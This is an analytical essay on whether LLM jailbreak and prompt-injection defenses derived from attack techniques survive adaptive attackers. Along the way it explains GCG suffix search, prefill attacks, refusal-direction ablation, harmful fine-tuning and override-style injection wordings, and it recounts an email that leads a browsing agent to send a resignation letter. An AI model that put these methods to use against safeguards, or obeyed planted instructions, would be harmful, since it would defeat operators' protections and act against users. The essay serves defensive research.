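# Do Defenses Built from Attack Techniques Inherit the Attacks' Fragility?

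## Attack techniques, their defensive uses and the adaptive test

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests for dangerous help and to follow the instructions of the people they serve. The models don't always do either. Red teams, which attack models to find their weaknesses, have developed many techniques for making them misbehave, and several groups of researchers have since used those techniques as defenses. The method that finds a string of characters to force compliance can also find one that forces refusal. The wording an attacker puts in a web page to divert a model from its task can also be used to direct the model back to it. These defenses often need few resources, and many do well in their first tests. Researchers disagree about whether they keep working once an attacker knows about them.

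### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the attacks into two families by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer by trying to get help that the designer wants the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by planting instructions in material that the model will read.

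Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, studied jailbreaks using a harmless toy problem. They defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple", and trained three small open models never to write it. When asked what mixing red and blue makes, one of these models answered "a color that is intermediate between the two". A jailbreak in this setting is any input that makes the model write "purple". This is easier to judge than the usual tests because anyone can check for a word, so nobody can dispute whether an attack worked.

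OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates a prompt injection against Atlas, a web browser with an agent, a model that clicks and types on the user's behalf. The attacker put an email in the user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

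With such an email, the operator and the attacker both want the model to drop one instruction and follow another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*, noticed this and reused the attackers' wording. The model reads the user's instruction, then the untrusted data, including anything an attacker has planted there, then a "shield prompt" in the style of an injection, and finally the user's instruction again. The shield prompt may tell the model to ignore everything above it, or may be written as if the model had already dealt with the earlier instructions.

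(Usage varies a little. Some researchers also speak of "direct" prompt injection, where the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions, and call the planted kind "indirect".)

### Four techniques and their defensive twins

**Adversarial suffixes.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the product of these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used this to automate jailbreaking. They appended a short run of tokens to a request and searched for the run that made the model most likely to open its answer by agreeing. Write $x$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $y^\star$ for the agreeable opening. The attacker then chooses $s$ to minimise

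$$L(s) = -\log p(y^\star \mid x, s).$$

The loss is zero when the opening is certain and grows as the opening becomes less likely. The objective covers only the opening because a model that starts by agreeing tends to comply.

The formula works for any target $y^\star$. If the target is a refusal, the same search returns a defensive suffix, which the operator adds to incoming requests. This is the core of Robust Prompt Optimization, the defense that Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) proposed in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*. The operator's task is harder than the attacker's because the operator needs one suffix that works on future requests, while an attacker may tune a suffix to a single request.

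Finding the tokens is the hard part. Tokens are discrete, so a search cannot move gradually from one to a slightly better one, and trying every substitution at every position would take far too much computation. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, narrows the search by using the model's gradients to estimate, at each step, which tokens would lower the loss most at each position in the suffix. It keeps the 256 most promising candidates per position, draws 512 single-token replacements at random from that pool, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the best. In their standard comparison, Zou and colleagues ran 500 such steps on a 20-token suffix, or 256,000 evaluations of the model. One suffix optimised on 25 harmful requests also worked for 84 percent of 100 new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta.

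**Prefilling.** A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the request and the answer so far, so whoever fixes the first few tokens influences the rest. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) defines a prefill attack as one in which the attacker supplies the first $k$ tokens, usually words that agree to the request, and the model generates from token $k+1$ onward. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine can do this without changing the prompt.

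Prefilling can also be used defensively, by starting the model's answer with a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) took two base models without safety training and started every answer with an apology and the words "but I cannot". On 330 harmful instructions, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma-7B. They explain this by "shallow alignment", meaning that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the later ones much as they were. The same explanation applies to adversarial suffixes, which make an agreeable opening likely, whereas prefilling imposes one.

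**Steering vectors.** Inside the model, each token corresponds at every layer to a long list of numbers, its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and on harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, $r$. With $\hat r$ for the same direction scaled to length one, the attack removes from every activation $x$ whatever lies along it:

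$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

After this edit, 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding $r$ increased refusals, even of harmless requests. A Gemma model with $r$ added refused to list the health benefits of yoga, responding that yoga can be dangerous.

An operator who wants more refusals can thus use the attacker's vector with the sign changed. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) tests this with one refusal vector, subtracting it to get past refusals and adding it to produce them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since complicated the picture of a single refusal direction by computing a separate direction for each of its evaluation sets. Defenders can also steer behaviors other than refusal. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) subtracts a direction from the activations of tool results,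 the text that an agent gets back from a search or a file, so that the model is less likely to treat that text as instructions.

**Attack generation for training.** Red teams increasingly use another model to invent attacks. The defensive counterpart is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the target on those attacks and rewards it for withstanding them. Unlike with the other three defenses, no part of the attack remains when the model is in use, only its effect on the weights.

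Developers can collect the attacks beforehand or generate them against the model as it changes. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI generates them. An attacker model is given a malicious goal and control over one part of the material the defender works with, such as a single search result. It tries out attacks on the defender, reads the results, revises, and submits a final version. The attacker is rewarded if that version succeeds within the rules, and the defender is rewarded for resisting it and finishing its original task. Both models are then updated and the process repeats, so the attacker has to look for new attacks as the defender gets stronger. OpenAI used this system to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues say they took this approach because collected sets of attacks are small and models quickly overfit to the patterns in them.

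### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack takes no account of the defense under test, and is typically a published list of prompts that worked on an earlier model. An adaptive attack is designed to beat that particular defense. The usual definition comes from research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls for an attack built after the defender has completely specified the defense, using full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model (the agreed list of what the attacker may know and do). If the defender changes the defense afterwards, the test starts again.

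The difference can be very large. Kim and colleagues gave their "purple" models a second round of training on questions that carried suffixes from greedy coordinate search. They then tried new suffixes optimised against the models from before this second round, and all three models avoided the word "purple" every time. When they reran the search against the newly trained models, the share of answers without the word fell to 8.7, 0 and 7.7 percent. The search method was the same, but it now targeted the models being tested. The new search took more effort, and for one model it needed a suffix of 300 tokens and 2,300 steps, up from 100 tokens and 500 steps. For the model with the 7.7 percent figure, the attack worked only after the attackers dropped the chat formatting used in its training.

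An adaptive test requires effort as well as knowledge. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses for image classifiers, even though the defenses' inventors had already attempted adaptive tests of their own. They concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tailored to the defense. By that standard, running an off-the-shelf search against a new safeguard is a weak test, and Nasr and colleagues complain that much work on language models does only that or less. Surviving the attacks somebody tried is useful evidence for a defense, but it doesn't prove that the defense is robust.

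An evaluator also has to decide how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker has the weights, activations and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs, sometimes with their probabilities. Nasr and colleagues give attackers ample computing power at every level of access, because they argue that a defense that can be broken in a day on a GPU cluster is not secure in the cryptographic sense.

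What an attacker can change is separate from what they can see. An attacker might control the text of the prompt, the opening of the answer, the activations or the weights. A person who downloads an open-weight model can change all of them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the weights of a safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples, and after six gradient steps its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. A customer of a hosted chatbot usually controls only their own messages, although some providers have also let customers prefill answers. The sender of the resignation email controlled one message in an inbox. Some attacks require seeing more of the model than they change. Greedy coordinate search, for example, needs gradients to find a suffix, but the suffix is then entered as ordinary text.

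### What a success rate measures

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, but they don't all calculate it the same way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89 percent on a Llama 2 model and greedy coordinate search scored 31 percent. The first method was scored on the best of 392 sampled answers per request, and the second on a single answer. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent requests with no jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model, drew 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting, and got a success rate of 83 percent.

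The same results can give very different attack success rates, depending on how researchers count successes. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 prefilling strategies on each harmful request. The best single strategy worked on 74 percent of requests to GLM-4.7, a large Chinese open-weight model. When they counted an attack as successful if any of the 23 strategies worked, the success rate approached 100 percent for nearly all the large models they compared.

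Measured success rates also depend on the test conditions. Arditi and colleagues built a version of their refusal edit into the weights of Llama-2 7B, and it succeeded on 22.6 percent of a standard set of harmful requests with the model's default system prompt and 79.9 percent without it. The judge, usually another model, also affects the results because it decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is right on 80 percent of the answers from each. The measured failure rates are 46 and 60 percent because the judge's errors are more often missed harmful answers for the first system and false alarms for the second. Some test requests labeled harmful are innocuous; one test set includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

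Success rates are therefore most informative when compared within a single study that keeps the requests, judge and number of tries the same and changes only the defense or the attack. Nasr and colleagues tested each defense largely on the benchmark its inventors had chosen, and they warn against using their figures to rank the defenses.

Any evaluation also has to measure benign utility, meaning how well the defended model does ordinary work when nobody is attacking. Kim and colleagues point out that a system that answers every question with "I don't know" is perfectly safe but useless. The refusal to discuss yoga is a minor example of the same problem. Chen and colleagues checked for it by measuring accuracy on question answering and sentiment classification with the shield prompt in place and no attack present.

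### Three meanings of inherited fragility

The charge that a defense "inherits the attack's fragility" can mean at least three things, and they call for different tests and different repairs.

One is override, in which the attacker cancels the defense with the technique that produced it. Nasr and colleagues recall an early case in which developers added the line "browsing: disable" to a prompt and attackers replied with "browsing: enable". Someone with access to the activations could likewise subtract a vector that an operator had added. Override works only if the attacker can write to the relevant channel, so the obvious fix is to remove that access.

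Another is overfitting, where the defense matches the attacks its builders used and fails on others. An attacker can succeed without copying or even knowing the defender's method if the new attack looks different enough from the old ones. Closing the channel to the attacker does not help if the failure lies in what the model learned. Building the defense with broader or continually renewed attacks might help, which is the hope behind GPT-Red.

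The remaining meaning is shared weakness, where the defense works only because the model has the flaw that the attack exploits. Chen and colleagues trace the success of injections to models' inability to tell instructions from data, and their shield prompt relies on the same readiness to obey whatever injection-style text comes last. A prefilled refusal works because a model continues from any opening it is given, even one it did not write. Such a defense may hold as long as the operator's text comes last, but it does not fix the flaw and offers no protection when the attacker's text comes last.

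A defense can have one of these weaknesses without the others. A user who can only type cannot change a steering vector inside a hosted model, but the vector may still miss injections unlike those used to compute it. A shield prompt may handle unfamiliar injections but fail against an attacker who can add text after it.

Each defense therefore needs to be tested against an attacker who knows the defense and optimises against it. If attack success rises again, the test should also identify which of the three routes the attacker took. Some researchers expect the strongest attacks to yield the strongest defenses, while others expect the side that moves second to win, however the defense is built. Either expectation could hold for one technique and fail for another, depending on who can write to the channel where the defense acts.

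## The view that effective attacks make effective defenses

The case for building defenses from attacks starts with an observation by Chen and colleagues that attackers and operators both want the model to switch from one instruction to another. A wording that works for one should therefore work for the other. Attackers have already found and published many such wordings, and an operator can use the most effective ones right away.

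Operators also have some advantages over attackers. They can place their text after everything an outsider has written, and they can keep it hidden. When they want the model to refuse, its safety training already favors that response. A shield prompt also needs no training, unlike StruQ, a defense that fine-tunes the model to keep instructions separate from data. Every new attack can also be tried as a defense, so the supply of new defenses should not run out.

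### Shield prompts

A little notation makes the construction easier to see. Write $s$ for the user's instruction, $x$ for the data it applies to, and $\oplus$ for joining two pieces of text. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) models an application as a program that sends $s \oplus x$ to a language model and returns the response. The attacker can change only the data. A typical injection adds a new instruction $s'$, preceded by some connecting text $c$ that makes the switch convincing, so the model receives

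$$s \oplus x \oplus c \oplus s'.$$

Chen and colleagues apply the same move again on the user's behalf:

$$s \oplus x \oplus c \oplus s' \oplus d \oplus s.$$

Here $d$ is the shield prompt. Without $d$, this is an older defense known as the sandwich, which only repeats the instruction after the data. Chen and colleagues add $d$, which they take from the texts that attackers use for $c$.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize a message in one sentence. In the message, a colleague moves Thursday's meeting to three o'clock, but somebody has added a line at the bottom asking the assistant to write a limerick about cats instead. An undefended assistant may well write the limerick. With the defense in place, the assistant reads, in order, the summary request, the colleague's message, the line about the limerick, the shield prompt, and the summary request again.

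The shield prompt has four variants, each copied from a known kind of injection. The "ignore" variant tells the model to disregard the earlier instructions and follow the next one. The "escape" variant uses line breaks and similar characters to make the text above look finished, so that the repeated request seems to start something new. In the "fake completion" variant, the operator adds an invented answer after the email, as though the assistant had already done what the email asked. An attacker uses this trick to make the user's task look done, while the operator uses it to make the limerick look done, so that only the summary remains.

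The last variant is a fake completion written in the model's own chat format. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the speakers' turns. If the operator puts those markers around the invented answer, the repeated request looks like a new message from the user.

The operator's job is slightly harder than the attacker's in one respect, because the operator still needs the model to use the legitimate content of the email. An attacker who plants a request for a limerick about cats can succeed even if the model ignores the rest of the email. The operator needs the model to ignore the planted request but still use the information that the meeting has moved to three o'clock.

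Chen and colleagues tested the shields on three open models, using 208 direct injections and 2,000 indirect ones. The hardest standard injection, the "combined" attack, joins several of the tricks above in one text. In the direct cases, a shield prompt cut its success rate against Llama 3 from 76.92 percent with no defense to 1.44 percent. The success rate of a gradient-based token search fell from 87.01 to 9.61 percent. Chen and colleagues report that their shields did better than the existing defenses they compared them with.

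These effects are large, and the samples are big enough that chance can't explain them. How far they carry over depends on what the attacker knew. In the main tests, the attacker could write only inside the data and used standard injections from earlier research. These attacks are static and suit an attacker who doesn't expect the operator to write anything after the data. Chen and colleagues treat an attacker who also imitates the chat format as a separate case. The gradient attack requires a more capable attacker, one who has the model's weights, but that attacker may not know the shield. An attacker with both would run the search on the complete prompt, including the shield and the repeated instruction, and look for tokens that still work despite them.

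### Does a stronger attack give a stronger shield?

Chen and colleagues also found that the techniques that fool models most often tend to make better defenses, although there are exceptions. This pattern would let an operator choose a defense by reading the attack literature.

A plausible reason for this view is that an injection's success rate roughly measures how reliably a piece of connecting text makes the model treat whatever comes next as its current task. A shield prompt needs to do the same thing. If fake completions produce this switch more reliably than plain orders, they should do so no matter whose instruction follows.

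The evidence is suggestive but limited, with four shield variants tested on three models for only a dozen combinations. For Llama 3.1, the published table of direct attacks has identical rows for the "ignore" and "escape" variants, which looks like a copying error and makes that comparison hard to use. Differences between good shields are also small in absolute terms. In a set of 208 cases, each case accounts for about half a percentage point, so two shields at 1.4 and 2.4 percent would differ by two emails.

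The attacker and the operator also face different tasks. The attacker's text has to override an instruction the model has just read from its user, while the operator's text has to override an injection that may use the same trick but has the advantage of coming last. Some of a shield's success may therefore come from its position and from repeating the user's instruction, both of which the plain sandwich also provides.

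Chen and colleagues' comparison supports ranking defenses by the strength of the attacks they were copied from. It does not show that even the top-ranked defense is strong enough against an attacker who has seen it.

### Robust Prompt Optimization

Shield prompts reuse wordings that people wrote, whereas Robust Prompt Optimization, by Zhou and colleagues, uses the attackers' search method to produce a defensive suffix. It makes the idea that strong attacks make strong defenses precise by training the suffix against whichever attack is currently doing best.

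Zhou and colleagues let the attacker keep trying jailbreaks of any kind until one works. The attacker can rewrite any part of the prompt that isn't reserved for the operator, up to the model's maximum input length. This threat model is broader than those most defenses of the time used.

Let $x$ be a harmful request, $A(x)$ the set of jailbroken versions of it, and $d$ the defensive suffix. The attacker's loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is small when the model is likely to comply, and the operator's loss $L_{\text{safe}}$ is small when it is likely to refuse. The operator wants the suffix that does best against the attacker's best move:

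$$\min_{d}\; L_{\text{safe}}(\tilde x^{\star}, d), \qquad \tilde x^{\star} = \arg\min_{\tilde x \in A(x)} L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde x, d).$$

Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective, although both players minimize a loss. Their losses are different, and what helps one player hurts the other. Adversarial training has the same structure, except that the developer adjusts the model's weights instead of the operator adjusting 20 tokens.

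Nobody can search all possible jailbreaks, so the algorithm uses three attacks. The first is GCG, the token search described earlier. The second is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary language, using the target's replies to revise it. The third is a popular handwritten role-play prompt from a website that collected jailbreaks.

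1. Take 25 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and attach the current defensive suffix to each.
2. Generate new GCG and PAIR attacks with that suffix in place. The handwritten prompt stays as it is.
3. For each instruction, keep the attack with the lowest adversarial loss, meaning the one that makes compliance most likely.
4. Improve the suffix against those attacks with one step of a GCG-style search, aimed at a refusal and testing 64 replacements.
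5. Repeat the token step 500 times in all, choosing new attacks every 50 steps.

The interval of 50 is a compromise, because generating attacks takes a lot of compute. Between selections, the suffix is optimized against slightly outdated attacks.

All of this ran on Llama-2-7B and took a few hours on one GPU. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the defensive suffix takes about an eighth of the computation of a GCG attack suffix, and they credit the models' existing tendency to refuse. Much of the reduction may come from testing fewer candidates, since the defensive search tests 64 per step and their GCG attack tests 512, eight times as many. The operator places the trained suffix after the user's message, as part of the system prompt, and can attach it to other models without retraining it.

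### What the suffix achieved

Zhou and colleagues first tested the suffix on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviors, against the three kinds of attack used in training. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 50 percent of PAIR attacks without a defense and 6 percent with the suffix. The rate fell from 76 to 6 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 82 to 16 percent for Vicuna, an older open chat model with little safety training. The success rate of GCG attacks fell to zero on all six models. Zhou and colleagues had not optimized anything on GPT-4, so the result suggests that a defensive suffix can transfer between models as attack suffixes do.

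The headline attack success rate of zero for Llama 2 is only a small improvement, because the undefended model had complied with just 4 percent of the PAIR attacks and 2 percent of the GCG attacks.

The suffix did little to protect Vicuna from the handwritten jailbreak, even though that jailbreak was part of the training. Without a defense, the jailbreak succeeded 79 percent of the time, almost as often as PAIR. The suffix lowered that to 70 percent, while simply having a model rephrase the prompt lowered it to 15. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Vicuna has too little safety training for the suffix to build on. The selection step may also have contributed. It ran on Llama 2, where this jailbreak never worked, so it would seldom have picked the handwritten prompt as the strongest attack. A defense trained against attacks that are strong on one model can miss attacks that are strong on another.

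The gains were much smaller on HarmBench, a larger benchmark of 400 behaviors that include copyright violations and requests tied to a particular context. Zhou and colleagues tested the suffix against six attacks there, four of which they had not used to train it.

| Model | Average attack success, no defense | With the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 48.0% | 29.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.7% | 3.2% |
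| GPT-3.5 | 27.2% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | 19.2% | 15.7% |

Even these averages somewhat overstate the suffix's effectiveness. On GPT-4, almost two thirds of the total improvement came from one attack, GCG, whose success rate fell from 22.3 to 9.0 percent. PAIR, which was also used in building the suffix, fell only from 33.8 to 31.2 percent. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a related attack that was not used, fell from 37.6 to 35.8 percent.

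So the same suffix on the same model cut PAIR's success rate by 44 points on one benchmark but by less than 3 on HarmBench. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker HarmBench results to new attacks and new kinds of behavior. New attacks can't explain the PAIR result, since both benchmarks include it. That leaves the new behaviors and differences in how the two benchmarks run attacks and judge answers. The suffix was trained on only 25 instructions, all from one collection, so it may well have learned to trigger refusals mainly for similar requests. This would be overfitting, as critics worry, but to the requests more than to the attacks.

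The defense slightly reduced performance in ordinary use. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations out of ten, Vicuna dropped from 6.57 to 5.96 and GPT-4 from 9.32 to 9.20. Scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed. Zhou and colleagues saw no unnecessary refusals of harmless prompts, but the models sometimes mentioned the strange suffix in their answers, mainly when the question was short. They suggest adding the suffix only to longer queries, because the stronger attacks make prompts longer anyway.

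Zhou and colleagues then let the attacker see the suffix and optimize on top of it. Against Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose from 16 to 20 percent and GCG's from 0 to 1 percent. Against Llama 2, both stayed at zero. Taken at face value, these results strongly support the view that a defense trained on adapting attackers can withstand them.

How much this result proves depends on how hard the attackers tried. Each GCG attack had a budget of 500 steps, the same as in the ordinary test. One of the retrained "purple" models broke only under a much longer search, so a defense can survive 500 steps and still be breakable. Llama 2 was also a poor model for exposing failures, because the attacks rarely worked on it even without the defense. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the suffix does not usually give full robustness, and that publishing it may lead others to develop attacks that break it.

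### What the theorem shows

Zhou and colleagues accompany their experiments with a mathematical argument, but it does not support their claim that optimizing their objective is "guaranteed to improve robustness, even on unseen instructions and attacks". If the claim were right, it would largely settle the question in favor of attack-derived defenses.

Let $\tau$ be the attack used in training and $\zeta$ a new one. Let $B(\tau)$ be the benefit of the suffix on the $n$ training requests, meaning the gain in safety over the undefended model under attack $\tau$, and let $B(\zeta)$ be the benefit to expect on new requests under the new attack. Finally, let $p$ be the probability that the new attack is stronger than the old one on a given request. In this notation, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

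$$B(\zeta) \;\ge\; B(\tau) - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}} + n\,p.$$

Because the last term has a plus sign, the theorem guarantees a larger benefit when the new attack is stronger more often. In the text below the theorem, Zhou and colleagues draw the opposite and more sensible conclusion, that protection may degrade when $p$ is high.

It would be natural to assume a misprint, but the proof in the appendix has the plus sign too, and it follows from the way they define the benefit. Write $U$ for the average safety of the undefended model and $D$ for that of the defended one, each under a given attack. The benefit against the new attack ought to be $D(\zeta) - U(\zeta)$. Zhou and colleagues define it as $D(\tau) - U(\zeta)$, so the defended model faces only the attack it was trained on, while the undefended model faces the new one. Then

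$$D(\tau) - U(\zeta) = \big[D(\tau) - U(\tau)\big] + \big[U(\tau) - U(\zeta)\big],$$

and the second bracket grows as the new attack gets stronger, because a stronger attack does more damage to the undefended model.

Suppose the undefended model is safe 50 percent of the time under the old attack and 20 percent under the new one. The suffix raises the first figure to 90 percent and leaves the second unchanged, so its real benefit against the new attack is zero. The definition in the proof instead gives a benefit of 90 minus 20, or 70 points, which is more than the 40 points gained against the old attack.

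The size of the term is also wrong, because the proof sets the expected value of a yes-or-no indicator to $np$ instead of $p$. With 25 requests and a 10 percent chance that the new attack is stronger, $np$ is 2.5, although the benefit can't exceed 1 under the proof's own assumptions. Zhou and colleagues also wrongly conclude that a suffix trained on a strong attack helps at least as much against a weak one. By their definition it helps less, because a weak attack leaves the undefended model with less room to improve.

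The square-root term, which covers the step from training requests to new ones, is a standard sampling bound. For 25 requests and 95 percent confidence it is about 0.24, so even a correct guarantee would allow the benefit to be 24 percentage points lower on new requests than on the training requests. This type of bound also applies only to a suffix chosen before the sample is drawn, whereas the algorithm chooses its suffix to fit the sample. The simplest correction, which allows for every possible 20-token string from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, raises the term to about 2, which is too large for the bound to guarantee any benefit.

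This does not affect the measured results, but it means that only experiments, such as those on HarmBench, support the claim that the suffix works against unfamiliar attacks.

### Training the attack and the defense together

Robust Prompt Optimization optimizes its defensive suffix for 50 steps before updating the attacks. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, alternate between attack and defense more often. Their algorithm places a 20-token attack string after the harmful request and a 15-token defensive string before it. Each round updates the attack string to make the model comply and then the defensive string to make it refuse, using the GCG method for both. After 100 rounds, the operator discards the attack string and keeps the defensive one.

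Mo and colleagues also put ordinary usefulness into the objective. The defensive string minimizes

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{benign}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{refuse}},$$

where $L_{\text{benign}}$ is small when the model gives the right answer to a harmless question. They used 25 harmful requests and 100 real search-engine questions. A smaller $\alpha$ gave more robustness and worse ordinary answers, and a longer string had a similar effect.

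On Vicuna-7B, the average success rate over five attacks fell from 70.8 to 1.8 percent. The defense string was trained only against GCG-style attacks, yet PAIR's success rate fell from 79 to 1 percent, and that of AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, fell from 72 to 5 percent. Zhou and colleagues had suggested that training on GCG alone might limit how well this defense transfers. It transferred well in these tests, which counts against the idea that a defender needs a broad mix of strong attacks. Zhou and colleagues' own ablations do not include a version without attack selection, so that step's contribution is unclear. With the defense added, Mo and colleagues' conversation scores rose slightly on Vicuna (from 6.55 to 6.68) and fell on GPT-4 (from 9.32 to 8.77).

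Unlike many security researchers, Mo and colleagues regard robustness against an attacker with full knowledge as an ideal that is too demanding in practice. They think a realistic attacker has neither the defensive string nor the model's parameters, because operators can keep both secret and monitor inputs and outputs. This position is reasonable for a hosted service, at least while the string and parameters remain secret.

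They ran the harder test anyway, giving the attacker access to both the model and the defense. GCG then succeeded on 23 percent of requests to Vicuna and AutoDAN on 37 percent. Both rates were near zero in the main test, and without the defense they were 92 and 72 percent.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, borrowed from AutoDAN instead of GCG because they wanted a defense that people could read, and GCG produces gibberish. They started with an ordinary sentence, had a language model write variations, and scored each one by how likely it made the target model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones helpfully. Over many generations, they swapped sentences between the best candidates and replaced words with synonyms, then added the highest-scoring candidate to the end of every user message.

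The resulting suffixes were readable but still hard to understand. The one selected for Llama 2 was "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." Xiong and colleagues compare it to a gentle reminder, but on its face it asks for more help. The suffix cut the average success rate of six attacks from 51.5 to 3.8 percent. On Mistral-7B, a model with weaker safety training, another suffix cut the average from 98.5 to 2.0 percent but somewhat lowered the quality of ordinary answers.

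The averages rose to 15.9 percent on Llama 2 and 46.9 percent on Mistral under adaptive attack. In the same tests, Robust Prompt Optimization averaged 52.6 percent on Llama 2. The Llama 2 averages cover somewhat different attacks in the two conditions, so it is fairer to compare individual attacks. The table lists several from the builders' own tests.

| Defense and model | Attack | No defense | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
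|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Prompt Optimization, Vicuna-13B | PAIR | 82% | 16% | 20% |
| Robust Prompt Optimization, Vicuna-13B | GCG | 58% | 0% | 1% |
| Prompt Adversarial Tuning, Vicuna-7B | PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| Prompt Adversarial Tuning, Vicuna-7B | GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| Defensive Prompt Patch, Llama-2-7B | GCG | 55% | 4% | 12% |
| Defensive Prompt Patch, Mistral-7B | GCG | 99% | 2% | 39% |
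| Defensive Prompt Patch, Mistral-7B | PAIR | 100% | 4% | 84% |

The rows come from different studies with different judges and budgets, so we can't use them to rank the defenses. But within each row, the adaptive figure is lower than the undefended one. A supporter of these methods can fairly say that the builders attacked their own work and some protection remained every time. That protection can be small, however. Against PAIR, which needs only the model's replies, the Mistral suffix in the last row went from stopping nearly everything to stopping about one attempt in six.

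The search method seems to matter less than one might expect. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in LLMs through Defensive Suffix Generation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also used gradients to optimize a suffix, but on very small models, and then applied it to models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Attack success fell by 11 percent on average. This effect is modest compared with the others, and it again depends on how well a suffix transfers from the model that produced it.

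The patch's position in the prompt may matter more. Xiong and colleagues trained six versions of their patch on Llama 2, three to go before the user's message and three to go after it. Against static GCG attacks the difference was small, with an average attack success rate of 13 percent for the prefixes and 6 percent for the suffixes. When the attacker optimized against the patch, the attack success rate was 57 percent for the prefixes and 15 percent for the suffixes.

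## The view that such defenses inherit the attacks' fragility

Some defensive strings lost much of their protection once their builders let an attacker optimise against them. Nasr and colleagues think we should expect this because the attacker acts second. Once an operator deploys a defense, the attacker can study it, try as many attacks as time and money allow, and stop at the first one that works. Building the defense from a strong attack doesn't change this order, and it may make matters worse if it leads the operator to prepare mainly for known attacks.

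### The advantage of moving second

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. An operator can deploy defense A, B or C and has one published attack to test them with. Attacks Y and Z would also work to some degree, but nobody has tried them yet. The table gives each attack's success rate against each defense.

| Defense | Published attack | Attack Y | Attack Z | Attacker's best result |
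|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 95% | 30% | 95% |
| B | 20% | 35% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 45% | 25% | 45% |

In a test with the published attack, A ranks first and C last. An attacker who knows which defense is in place will use Y against A or C and Z against B, which reverses the ranking. If the operator trusts the test and deploys A, the attacker succeeds 95 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent if the operator works out the last column and deploys C.

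Part of this loss comes from the weak test and part from the operator having to move first. If the attacker had to commit to an attack first, the attacker would do best with Y, the operator would respond with B, and the attack would succeed 35 percent of the time. Having the operator move first therefore raises the attack's success rate by 10 percentage points even with perfect testing, and relying on the published attack raises it by another 50.

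The order of play matters in the same way outside this example. If $s(d,a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ against defense $d$, then

$$\min_d \max_a s(d,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \min_d s(d,a).$$

The operator commits first on the left side of the inequality, and the attacker commits first on the right. For any defense $d$ and any attack $a$, the best attack on $d$ does at least as well against $d$ as $a$ does, and $a$ does at least as well against $d$ as against the defense that handles it best. The attacker therefore does at least as well moving second as moving first, and can do better.

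An operator can recover some of the difference by being unpredictable. Suppose the operator in the example chose at random, using B four-ninths of the time and C the rest, and the attacker couldn't tell which was running. No attack would then have an average success rate above about 41 percent.

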